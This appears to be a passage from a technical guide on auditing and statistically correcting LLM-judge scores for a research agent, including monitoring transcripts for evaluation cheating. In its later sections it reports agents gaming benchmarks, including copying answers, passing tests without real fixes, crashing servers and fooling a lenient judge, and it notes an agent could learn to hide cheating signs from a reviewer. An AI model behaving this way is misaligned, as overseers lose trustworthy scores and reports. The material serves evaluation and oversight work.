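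*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time. The study covers one task and models from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

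Other judges are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests answers to legal questions, the judge often failed answers that were correct but not specific enough. The judge's kappa, sensitivity and specificity below are calculated from the study's counts.

| | Research agent's judge | Judge in *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 81% | 88% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.74 |
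| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 60% | 97% |
| Pass rate according to people | 60% | 72% |
| Pass rate according to the judge | 73% | 62% |

The research agent's judge overstates the agent's performance by 13 points, while the legal judge understates the performance of the system it grades by 10. An operator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the automated pass rate for such errors, but knowing only how often the judge agrees with human graders is not enough.

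General standards for kappa don't help much here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge with a kappa below about 0.41 to supplement human verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews ten studies that report kappa between judges and experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88. The research agent's judge is above the minimum and close to the bottom of the healthcare range, yet it misses two in five bad briefs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad brief can do.

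**Agreement on rankings** is even less informative about the pass rate. A judge that scores every brief three points too low will rank them perfectly but pass too few. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 versions of automated judges with workers who had experience in the relevant occupations. When a worker rated one answer above another, 25 of the versions put the pair in the same order at least 60% of the time, counting ties as half. But the share of answers they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Each answer had only one human rating, so the comparison is noisy, but random errors by workers could not explain such a wide range.

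### Whether human judgement is a good enough standard

The evidence supports the objection that human auditors make mistakes, disagree with one another and can be swayed by style.

In *GDPval*, experts who compared pieces of work from their own occupation agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, which looks poor against a standard of 100% but is close to what another expert would achieve. Training and blinding do not guarantee agreement. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), pairs of trained, blinded raters graded the same documents and reached a weighted kappa of only 0.21. (The weighted form penalises large disagreements more than small ones.)

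People also make the same mistakes, which limits what a majority vote can correct, as with a panel of judges. In the DeepMind experiment, the majority vote of about five or six unpractised raters was right only 80.6% of the time. Five such raters with independent errors would have been right about 90% of the time.

Style accounts for some shared mistakes. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found no significant difference in how readily AI advisers persuaded people of true and false answers. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average.

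How much these faults matter depends on whether the judge shares them. Random human error makes an accurate judge look worse than it is. Suppose the judge is perfect, 60% of briefs are truly good, and people are wrong about a random 10% of briefs. People will then reject 42% of the briefs, and one in seven of those will be good. Because the judge correctly passes these good briefs, its specificity will appear to be 86% instead of 100%.

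When human graders make the same errors as the judge, the judge looks more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 briefs are bad, the judge passes 40 of them, and 20 of those 40 are so polished that people accept them too. The audit then counts only 80 briefs as bad, of which the judge rejected 60, so its specificity appears to be 75% when it is really 60%. Overestimating the judge is the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that has learned to please the judge may please people in the same way.

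**Written criteria** help most when the operator can break quality down into specific questions. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gave three raters detailed pass-or-fail criteria, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of the time. This comparison covered only substantive facts, figures and structure, so it is weak evidence about matters of taste. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect research integrity, three annotators using a shared decision rubric also agreed closely, with kappas of 0.85 to 0.89.

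Raters of the research agent's briefs could answer questions such as "Does the cited page contain this figure?" before giving an overall verdict. They then have to open the source, so a confident style has less influence on them. These questions can't catch problems that the criteria leave out, so raters also need a place to report anything else that makes a brief unusable. If raters still disagree, the criteria may be the cause. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes that a measure should count in a decision only if the kappa between graders is at least 0.6, and that the operator should revise the rubric if it is lower.

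Experts are necessary when recognising a fault takes background knowledge, as with a brief that misreads a clinical trial. They add less when raters are given everything they need. The task in *Beyond Case Law* did not require specialist legal knowledge, and its two raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents. They reached a kappa of 0.88.

Experts also disagree about what is important. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked expert scientists to assess comments from reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals. Their agreement on whether a comment was significant was only 0.44 on AC1, another measure that allows for chance. AI models given the same task agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.88, but much less with the experts. Replacing the human raters with several models would therefore make the verdicts more consistent, but would also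 change the standard behind them.

**Adjudication** helps when evidence can settle the disagreement. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. About four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so the figure mostly reflects how often the specialists missed errors, not how well they check ordinary claims.

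AI fact-checkers then challenged the specialists' verdicts, and the specialists decided whose evidence was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden tests reached 90.9%. An analysis of the decisions shows why this worked better than just displaying an AI's answer. Specialists changed their verdict about 80% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, while the AI misled them only about 17% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. But on 11% of the claims, both were wrong and stayed wrong.

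Those remaining errors make it risky to recheck only the cases where people and the judge disagree. The research agent's audit has 38 such briefs. If reviewers side with the judge on ten of them after a second look, agreement rises from 81% to 86%, but nobody has looked for mistakes among the 162 briefs on which both agreed. The operator should also recheck a random sample of those 162, and report the original blind results alongside the revised ones.

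A similar comparison can mislead when an audit averages several people's scores. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed more closely with the average of three human scores than the people agreed with one another. The researchers think this was probably because averaging removes individual noise. To test whether a judge is as reliable as a person, the operator should compare both with the average of other people's scores.

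The operator can also measure how often its raters miss faults. Like Huang and colleagues, it can add briefs with known errors to the shuffled pile and leave them out of the pass rate. If raters catch 16 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about a fifth of similar faults in real briefs, although 20 tests give only a rough estimate. The planted errors should be in fluent, well-presented briefs, because those are most likely to deceive both people and the judge.

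## Correcting the automated score with the audit

The research agent's judge is too lenient. It passes 73% of the briefs, while people accepted only 60% of the 200 they audited. A corrected score estimates the share of briefs that people would accept by using the audit to remove the error in the judge's verdicts. Reporting only the audit's 60% would waste the judge's verdicts on the other 1,800 briefs.

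### Using sensitivity and specificity

In the audit, the judge passed 95% of good briefs (its sensitivity) and failed 60% of bad ones (its specificity). If *θ* is the share of briefs that people would accept, the judge's expected pass rate *p* is:

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.73 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.60

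Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that act as judges.

With the research agent's figures, the first equation becomes *p* = 0.40 + 0.55*θ*. An agent that never wrote a good brief would still score 40%, and one that always did would score 95%. The judge therefore overrates any agent with a true pass rate below 89% and underrates any better one. It also understates progress, because a real improvement of ten points raises the score by only 5.5 points.

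The formula fails if the judge is no better than chance, since sensitivity and specificity then add up to 1 and the divisor is zero. If the judge is only slightly better than chance, the divisor is small and magnifies every error in the other figures.

### Using the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. In the audit, the judge passed 32 briefs that people rejected and failed six that people accepted, so it passed 26 too many. Subtracting this average error from its score gives:

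0.73 − (32 − 6) / 200 = 0.60

Both corrections match the audit's own figure because the judge passed 73% of the audited briefs and 73% of the rest. In practice, chance usually makes these two rates differ by a few points. Suppose the judge had passed 76% of the unaudited briefs. The audited briefs were then probably slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate should rise above 60%. The methods differ in how far they raise it, but they all fit one formula:

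corrected score = *a* + *λ* × (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₐ)

Here *a* is the share of audited briefs that people accepted, and *p*ᵤ and *p*ₐ are the judge's pass rates on the unaudited and audited briefs. The weight *λ* sets how much the judge's pass rates affect the estimate. The margins in the table are for the original case, where both pass rates are 73%.

| Method | Weight *λ* | Estimate if the judge passes 76% of unaudited briefs | 95% margin of error |
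|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 0 | 60.0% | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 0.60 | 61.8% | ±5.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 1 | 63.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 1.82 | 65.5% | ±9.6 points |

When sensitivity and specificity come from the same audit, correcting for them is the same as using a weight of 1 / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 1.82, in the formula.

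*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) shows how to calculate the weight that gives the narrowest interval. People accept 78% of the briefs that the judge passes and 11% of those it fails. The best weight is the difference between these rates multiplied by the unaudited share of briefs: (0.78 − 0.11) × 0.9 = 0.60.

### Where the margins come from

With *m* audited and *n* unaudited briefs, the variance of the corrected score is:

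variance = *θ*(1 − *θ*)/*m* + *λ*² × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) − 2*λc*/*m*

The first term is the noise from which briefs people happened to grade, and it is the only term left if the operator ignores the judge. The second is the noise that the judge's pass rates add. The third is the noise they cancel. If the audit happens to include unusually good briefs, the judge also tends to pass more of them, and the correction can allow for this. The quantity *c* is the covariance between the judge's verdicts and people's. The judge and people agree in accepting 57% of the audited briefs, so *c* is 0.57 − 0.73 × 0.60 = 0.132.

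At full weight, the three terms sum to 0.00120 + 0.00110 − 0.00132 = 0.00098. The square root is about 3.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of 6.1 points.

As the weight increases, the variance falls until the best weight, then rises. At twice the best weight, the corrected score is only as precise as the audit alone, and beyond that it is less precise. For the research agent, this limit is about 1.2. Full weight is just below that, so it improves precision a little, but a weight of 1.82 makes the estimate much less precise. Judging by its margin of error, the sensitivity and specificity correction is no more informative than an ordinary audit of about 100 briefs, although people graded 200.

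### Why a mediocre judge adds little

With the best weight, the margin depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and people's:

margin = margin of the audit alone × √(1 − *ρ*² × *n*/(*n* + *m*))

The correlation for the research agent is 0.61, which gives 6.8 × √(1 − 0.37 × 0.9) = 5.6 points. Without a judge, an operator would have to audit about 300 briefs to get the same precision, so the judge's 1,800 extra verdicts improve precision as much as about 100 more human verdicts would.

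The next table repeats the calculation for other judges, again with a true pass rate of 60% and 200 audited briefs out of 2,000. The audit alone gives ±6.8 points in every row.

| Sensitivity and specificity of the judge | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Full weight | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | ±16.9 | ±7.9 | ±6.3 |
| 95% and 60% (the research agent's) | ±9.6 | ±6.1 | ±5.6 |
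| 90% and 90% | ±5.9 | ±4.9 | ±4.5 |
| 95% and 95% | ±4.2 | ±3.8 | ±3.6 |

All three corrections are useful when the judge is excellent, and it hardly matters which one is used. If the judge is poor, the other two do harm but the tuned weight does not, because it shrinks towards zero and the audit then determines the result.

### What happened with real judges

Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no other standard estimator is more precise than the tuned version when verdicts are pass or fail. Both proofs require a random audit. To test the methods, they took 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of chatbots, kept 10% of the votes as an audit and hid the rest. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the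 90% intervals had these average widths from end to end:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned weight and equivalent methods | 27–30 points |
| Full weight | 35–44 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 76–96 points |

An interval 96 points wide is almost useless for estimating a percentage. Even the tuned intervals are no narrower than those from human votes alone, which the usual formula puts at about 23 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes. The judges added little information because they were close to guessing on some pairs, where their sensitivity and specificity added up to as little as 1.14 (guessing gives 1).

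Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to be more precise than human grading alone, even with unlimited judged outputs. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

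The correction removed most of the bias. GPT-4.1-mini judged six chatbots, and human votes on 10% of the comparisons served as the audit. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time and were 18 to 27 points wide.

Lyu and Thompson report the most discouraging results. They treated only some of their 4,501 worker ratings as available and used automated judges to help estimate the average for the whole set. When the judges' scores had full weight, the corrected estimates varied up to 1.8 times as much as estimates from the human ratings alone. With a tuned weight, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.02, so the judges made almost no difference.

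This is consistent with the theory, because even after recalibration the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings, which limits the possible reduction in the margin to about 4%. The research agent's judge explains 37%. Random differences between workers probably explain part of the gap, but an operator who grades each output once faces the same noise.

Better judges may not solve this for the most capable agents. Lyu and Thompson cite a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

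A judge can still be worth running even if it adds little to the precision of the monthly score. It reads every brief, so it can flag suspect ones before they reach a client, and it gives developers feedback on the development set.

### Choosing which outputs to audit

The precision of the sensitivity and specificity correction depends on how many good and bad briefs people grade. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of audits between them:

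bad briefs / good briefs ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the research agent, this ratio is 0.37 × 2.83, or about 1.05, so an audit of 200 should contain about 102 bad briefs and 98 good ones. A random draw would contain about 80 and 120. The change reduces the margin from 9.6 points to 9.2. The rule assumes that the judge is accurate, but this one isn't. Minimising the variance directly gives 120 bad briefs and 80 good ones, for a margin of 9.0. Both results are still less precise than a random audit on its own.

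The rule is also hard to follow, because nobody knows whether a brief is good until a person has graded it. Lee and colleagues first estimate the judge's error rates from a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten bad outputs, then collect the rest in the recommended proportions. This suits an operator who already has graded outputs. An operator who starts with none could use the judge's verdicts to choose which briefs to grade, but would then have to weight the results, as with any stratified sample.

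With the tuned weight, the audit needs no special allocation between passed and failed briefs. The best audit would contain about 156 briefs that the judge passed and 44 that it failed, and a simple random draw contains about 146 and 54.

### Correcting graded scores

Many judges give a grade instead of a pass or fail. The simplest correction is to find out how often people accept briefs at each grade, then weight these rates by how common the grades are. Suppose the research agent's judge divided the briefs it passes into "strong" and "adequate":

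| Judge's grade | Share of all briefs | Audited briefs | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 80 | 74 (92.5%) |
| Adequate | 33% | 66 | 40 (60.6%) |
| Fail | 27% | 54 | 6 (11.1%) |

The corrected pass rate is 0.40 × 92.5% + 0.33 × 60.6% + 0.27 × 11.1% = 60%. The margin falls from 5.6 points to 5.3 because the extra grade separates briefs that people nearly always accept from those they often reject. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, estimating each grade separately like this gave narrower intervals than assuming that human scores rise in a straight line with the judge's.

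The operator should directly correct the figure it will report. Lyu and Thompson found that one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, differed from workers by only 0.12 points on average on a nine-point scale. But its scores bunched near the cut-off for acceptable work, so it accepted 78% of answers when workers accepted 61%. Correcting the judges' average scores and then applying the cut-off left a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Correcting the acceptance rate directly reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant based on the workers' ratings did equally well without any judge, so an accurate corrected figure is not evidence that the judge can tell good work from bad.

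An operator who needs the full distribution of grades can use an extension of Lee and colleagues' formula. It relies on a table of how often the judge gives each possible grade to outputs that deserve a particular grade. With six grades, the table has 36 entries. In their simulation of 1,000 papers, the judge rated 312 "weak accept" when 250 deserved that grade, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265. The table is less reliable for rare grades because the audit contains few examples of them, so the operator may have to merge some grades.

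Correcting each individual score requires a model of how human scores relate to the judge's. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compares a straight-line correction with a flexible neural network. The judge's scores averaged 0.71 points too high on a five-point scale, and both methods reduced that average error to 0.08 points or less.

| Human-style labels | Average error per item, straight line | Average error per item, neural network |
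|---|---|---|
| 100 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.320 |

With 100 labels, the straight line reproduced the overall distribution of scores better. It can also use information from other rubrics to help fit a new rubric that has only five labels. If the slope falls below about 0.3, Morandi advises the operator to investigate the judge's prompt, because the judge's scores are then a poor indicator of quality.

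This is weak evidence about real judges. Morandi used GPT-4 scores in place of human ratings and generated the judge's scores artificially. The artificial scores were built to follow a curve that no straight line could fit, so the neural network was bound to do better with enough data. The advice for small audits is still sensible, because 200 briefs are too few to fit a complicated model reliably.

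### Correcting groups of outputs

A correction that is right overall can be wrong for every part of the total. Suppose half of the research agent's briefs are long, and the judge is particularly lenient with those:

| | Judge's pass rate | People would accept | Judge's rate minus 13 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short briefs | 60% | 56% | 47% |
| Long briefs | 86% | 64% | 73% |
| All briefs | 73% | 60% | 60% |

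Subtracting the average error from both groups leaves long briefs looking 26 points better than short ones, when the real gap is eight. An operator who acted on this might tell the agent to write longer briefs.

The remedy is to correct each group separately and combine the results, weighted by group size. This takes more human grading, because ten audited briefs are too few for a useful correction within a group.

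The problem becomes harder when there are many overlapping groups, such as long medical briefs with few sources. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses it with multicalibration, which adjusts a judge's stated confidence until its average error is small in every group at every level of confidence. The method applies to judges that choose the better of two answers, and it is trained on human preferences and a numerical representation of the text. The groups can include answers that appeared first, longer answers and answers from the judge's own model family.

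The operator doesn't have to name every group. The paper proves that the correction also limits the bias in an unnamed group if the representation captures either the judge's errors or group membership well enough. It also constructs a case where neither condition holds and bias remains in a group, even though the judge looks perfectly calibrated overall. The operator can avoid this problem for a known group by naming it. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups, and it applies to preferences, so it doesn't directly give a corrected pass rate.

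### Checking the assumptions

All of these corrections estimate what the raters would accept, so they inherit any mistakes the raters make. They also depend on how the operator drew the audit and on whether the judge behaves in the same way on audited and unaudited work. An operator can check some of this:

- **Compare the judge's pass rates on audited and unaudited briefs.** With 200 and 1,800 briefs, chance alone should produce a gap of more than 6.5 points only about once in 20 audits. A bigger gap suggests that the draw wasn't random.
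- **Compare the judge's errors across groups.** If they differ by length, topic or number of sources, the operator should correct those groups separately.
- **Rehearse the correction on briefs that people have already graded.** The operator can take 1,000 graded briefs, hide 800 of the human verdicts, correct the judge's score with the other 200, and see whether the interval contains the rate for all 1,000. Repeating this with different random splits shows how often the method fails. In the experiments by Lyu and Thompson, tuned 95% intervals contained the true value between 92% and 96% of the time.

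A random audit of the current month's briefs satisfies the main assumption, and the tuned weight is then the best choice. The choice is harder when the operator applies an old audit to new work. Suppose the judge's pass rate rises to 84% the following month and nobody has carried out a new audit. With last month's figures, the methods give:

| Method | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 84% |
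| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% |
| Full weight | 71% |
| Tuned weight | 67% |
| Last month's audit alone | 60% |

If the agent has really improved and the judge is as accurate as before on both good and bad briefs, the true rate is 80%. Only the sensitivity and specificity correction gives this figure. The other corrections work only if the judge's average error, or the share of passed briefs that are good, has stayed the same, and both change when the mix of good and bad work changes. Lee and colleagues recommend their correction for this reason, despite its wide intervals. Chen and colleagues, who recommend the tuned weight, leave changes in the mix to future work.

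But the agent may instead have learned to get unacceptable briefs past the judge. If people would now accept only 50% of its briefs and the judge's specificity has fallen from 60% to 27%, the judge also passes 84%. Every figure in the table would be the same, and too high. The sensitivity and specificity correction would be off by 30 points, a larger error than that of either version of prediction-powered inference. Because the judge's scores are identical in both cases, no calculation can distinguish this one from real improvement without new human verdicts.

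The sensitivity and specificity correction can also fail when neither the agent's skill nor the judge has changed. If clients start requesting longer briefs, and the judge is more lenient with long ones, its overall specificity falls. Correcting the scores for long and short briefs separately solves this, as long as the judge's error rates within each group stay stable.

### Deciding whether a floor is met

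With the tuned weight, the research agent's corrected score is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 66%. The operator can compare this interval with a floor for the share of acceptable briefs:

| Floor | Position of the interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Entirely above the floor | Met |
| 55% | On both sides of the floor | Not shown to be met |
| 70% | Entirely below the floor | Not met |

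The judge's uncorrected score would have led to the wrong decision. With 2,000 briefs, the margin of error from random variation is only 1.9 points, so a score of 73% appears to prove that the agent meets a floor of 70%. Scoring more briefs would narrow this margin but wouldn't correct the judge's errors.

An unclear result is not evidence that the agent falls below the floor. If the agent's true pass rate is 60% and the floor is 55%, an audit of 200 briefs has only about a 42% chance of showing that the agent meets the floor. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 550 briefs with the tuned weight, or 750 without the judge. The operator should decide before the audit what an unclear result means. If a bad brief could do serious harm, the operator should not release the agent until the evidence is clear.

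The operator also has to choose the method in advance, since the choice can change the decision. The lower end of the interval is 54.4% with the tuned weight, 53.9% with full weight and 53.2% with the audit alone, so only the tuned weight would show that a floor of 54% is met. The operator could also use a one-sided 95% limit, since arguably only the lower limit matters for a floor. That limit is 55.3%, which would just clear the floor of 55%, but using it doubles the chance of approving an agent that is exactly at the floor, from 2.5% to 5%. Either the one-sided limit or the two-sided interval is defensible if the operator chooses it before seeing the results.

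These intervals describe the agent's underlying pass rate, the relevant figure for decisions about future work. If the operator only wants to know how many of this month's 2,000 briefs were acceptable, the tuned margin falls to 5.1 points, because people have already graded a tenth of them.

### What a report should state

Lyu and Thompson propose a reporting standard for scores from automated judges. It asks evaluators to name the quantity they want to measure before they choose a judge, and to confirm the result on data that played no part in that choice. Combined with the corrections above, it suggests that a report on the research agent should include:

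- **The quantity and the period:** the share of briefs that trained raters would accept, for a named month and version of the agent.
- **The judge's uncorrected score:** 73%, or 1,460 of 2,000 briefs, with the judge's model, prompt and settings.
- **The audit:** 200 briefs drawn at random, its date, how often two raters agreed, and all four counts (114, 6, 32 and 48) so that readers can repeat the calculation.
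- **The judge's error rates:** sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 60%, with intervals, and separate figures for any group where they differ.
- **The corrected score and method:** 60%, with a 95% interval of 54% to 66%, from prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight of 0.60.
- **The result from the audit alone:** 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67%, which shows how little the judge added.
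- **The floor and the decision:** the minimum, the rule that the operator fixed in advance, and whether the result was met, not met or unclear.

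## Repeating the audit and replacing a failing evaluator

A corrected score relies on error rates from one month, for one version of the agent and one version of the judge. These conditions can change. Developers give the agent new instructions and tools, the judge's provider may update the model without renaming it, and clients start asking for longer briefs or new subjects. The agent's behaviour can also shift without a new version, as when one of Arcadia's agents began to optimise for the held-out score partway through a run. The operator therefore has to repeat the audit and plan what to do if the judge gets worse.

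### When to audit

| When | What the research agent's operator does |
|---|---|
| Every month | Has people grade 200 briefs drawn at random, even if nothing seems to have changed |
| Before releasing a new version of the agent | Has people grade briefs from the old and new versions in one shuffled pile |
| Before changing the judge's model, prompt or settings | Runs the new judge on briefs that people have already graded |
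| When clients or topics change | Checks whether the next sample will contain enough of the new work, and adds to it if not |
| When the judge's pass rate moves by more than four points in a month | Draws an extra audit sample immediately |

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other evaluators, advises revalidating the whole set-up whenever the judge's model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

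The four-point limit in the last row is three standard errors for two months of 2,000 briefs. It applies to rises as well as falls, because a sudden improvement may mean the agent has found a weakness in the judge. Poolside discovered its leak because one benchmark score jumped while the others did not.

An extra audit can be smaller than the monthly one, but it will then detect only large changes. With 50 briefs, the gap between the judge's pass rate and people's would have to change by about 14 points to exceed two standard errors.

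### A second month

Suppose the operator audits another 200 briefs the next month. The judge passes 170 and people accept 116. Both accept 114, the judge alone passes 56, people alone accept 2, and both reject 28.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 73% | 85% |
| People's pass rate | 60% | 58% |
| Gap | 13 points | 27 points |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| Specificity | 60% | 33% |
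| Bad briefs among those the judge passes | 22% | 33% |

To test whether the gap has really grown, let *b* be the number of briefs that only the judge passes, *c* the number that only people accept, and *n* the size of the audit. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is:

√(((*b* + *c*)/*n* − gap²) / *n*)

This gives standard errors of 2.9 points for the first month and 3.3 for the second. The standard error of the change is √(2.9² + 3.3²), or 4.4 points, so the 14-point increase is about 3.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change that large in roughly one in 650 comparisons.

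The operator can detect the problem only by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. The human pass rate fell by just two points, with a standard error of 4.9, which would not have been enough to cause concern. The judge's score would have looked encouraging, even after correction with the first month's sensitivity and specificity, which would still have given 82%.

**Alarm limits.** An operator who investigates every change of two standard errors has about a 43% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent comparisons. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance is about 3%. A sensible rule is to draw more briefs when the change reaches two standard errors and to stop relying on the judge when it reaches three. The operator should also compare each month's audit with the first audit of the current judge, because a gap that widens by three points a month would never look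 alarming from one month to the next.

### Finding the cause

The figures fit several explanations. The agent may have learned to write bad briefs that the judge accepts, or the judge may have become more lenient. It is also possible that the agent really improved while the raters became stricter. The operator can separate these explanations in four steps:

1. **Run the current judge on last month's 200 briefs.** It should see the same saved copies of the cited pages. If it passes about 146 again, the judge has not changed. If it passes about 170, it has become more lenient. A few verdicts will change by chance, so the operator should count the changes in each direction.
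2. **Check the raters.** The operator mixes 50 of last month's briefs into the new pile without identifying them. If the raters now reject many that they previously accepted, their standard has changed.
3. **Give the previous version of the agent this month's topics.** If its briefs also produce a gap of about 27 points, the new topics are probably the cause. If the gap is still about 13 points, the new version is the likely cause.
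4. **Read the agent's transcripts.** A transcript is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. The operator reads those for the 56 briefs that only the judge passed, and compares them with a random sample of the others.

Suppose the judge passes 148 of the old briefs, the raters are consistent and the previous version shows the old gap. The transcripts might then reveal that the new version cites pages after reading only their summaries in search results. The judge would miss this because the citations look normal.

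Dubois and colleagues suggest reading other transcripts, such as those of successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and hard tasks solved by an agent that failed easier ones. Transcripts can also explain a score that is too low. In their example, a model did badly on hacking challenges partly because it refused to attempt some steps.

### CAISI's search for cheating

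NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating. There were too many for people to read, so it built a tool, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models reviewed each transcript using the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and identified the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least five, and people checked every case in which cheating had led to a success.

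| Benchmark | How the agent cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found an answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a general fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server instead of using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

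The first three rows are based on only four, two and five cases. All the figures are minimums, because the tool may have missed some cases. Attempts were much more common than successes. CAISI found that all 14 models tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, but none succeeded. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Jain's 2026 audit found far more copying on another coding benchmark.

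### Why a person should decide

When such a tool flags a transcript, a person should review it, and the flag itself should not change the score. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with overzealous reviewers, since people can remove false alarms but cannot recover cases that nobody flagged. One of CAISI's simpler rules flagged every internet search.

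False alarms can outnumber real cases even with a fairly accurate reviewer. Suppose 20 of the research agent's 2,000 briefs involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the honest briefs. It would flag 117 briefs, 99 of them honest. Automatically failing every flagged brief could wrongly lower the agent's score by up to five points.

Some tools do much better. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), people checked samples of flagged runs on three benchmarks and agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags. They did not measure how many cases the tool had missed, because the transcripts were too long. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to review unflagged transcripts too, ideally with raters who do not know what the tool found.

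An automatic penalty would also make the reviewer part of the score. An agent trained on that score could learn to hide the signs the reviewer looks for, and the operator would lose an independent check.

CAISI suggests that people find and discard the affected runs when violations are rare, but it allows for adding a judge that automatically fails runs that break the stated rules when violations are common across a benchmark. Adding this judge changes the evaluator, so the new combination needs its own audit. For the research agent, a person should confirm each case, and the record should include the original verdict, the change and the reason for it.

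### Testing a judge with planted defects

Between audits, an operator can test the judge by planting errors in work that people have accepted. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, for agents that write themselves reusable guidance, called skills. The system tracks how often the judge passes work done with each skill and retires a skill when that rate falls to 45% or below.

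If the judge passes a share *q* of bad work (one minus its specificity), even a skill that always fails has an observed pass rate of *q*. If *q* is above 45%, the system can't reliably retire that skill, no matter how much data it collects. The research agent's judge had a *q* of 40% in the first month, so under this rule a skill would have to fail at least 91% of the time before the system retired it. In the second month *q* was 67%, so the system couldn't reliably retire even a skill that always failed.

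Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding errors to an automated checker's grades. In one set of tasks, the system retired about seven skills per run when the grades were correct and none once *q* reached 45%. Random errors in both directions did not stop retirement. The agent's overall score often held steady after retirement stopped, so it did not reveal the failure. Even with correct grades, the skills brought no detectable overall improvement, so the experiments don't show that working retirement produces better reports.

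The team inserted seven kinds of defect, one at a time, into 155 report sections to find out which errors a grader detects. Five kinds were structural, such as a missing summary or a citation to a nonexistent source. The other two changed the meaning.

| Planted defect | Caught by simple code | Flagged by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural defects | 100% | Often, but with little effect on its quality score for some |
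| A changed digit in a figure | 5% | 98.5% |
| A reversed claim, such as "growth" changed to "decline" | 0% | 92.7% |

Simple code and the judge caught different errors. The judge's quality score hardly changed for some defects, so the test should measure the verdict the operator uses, not just whether the judge's comments mention the fault.

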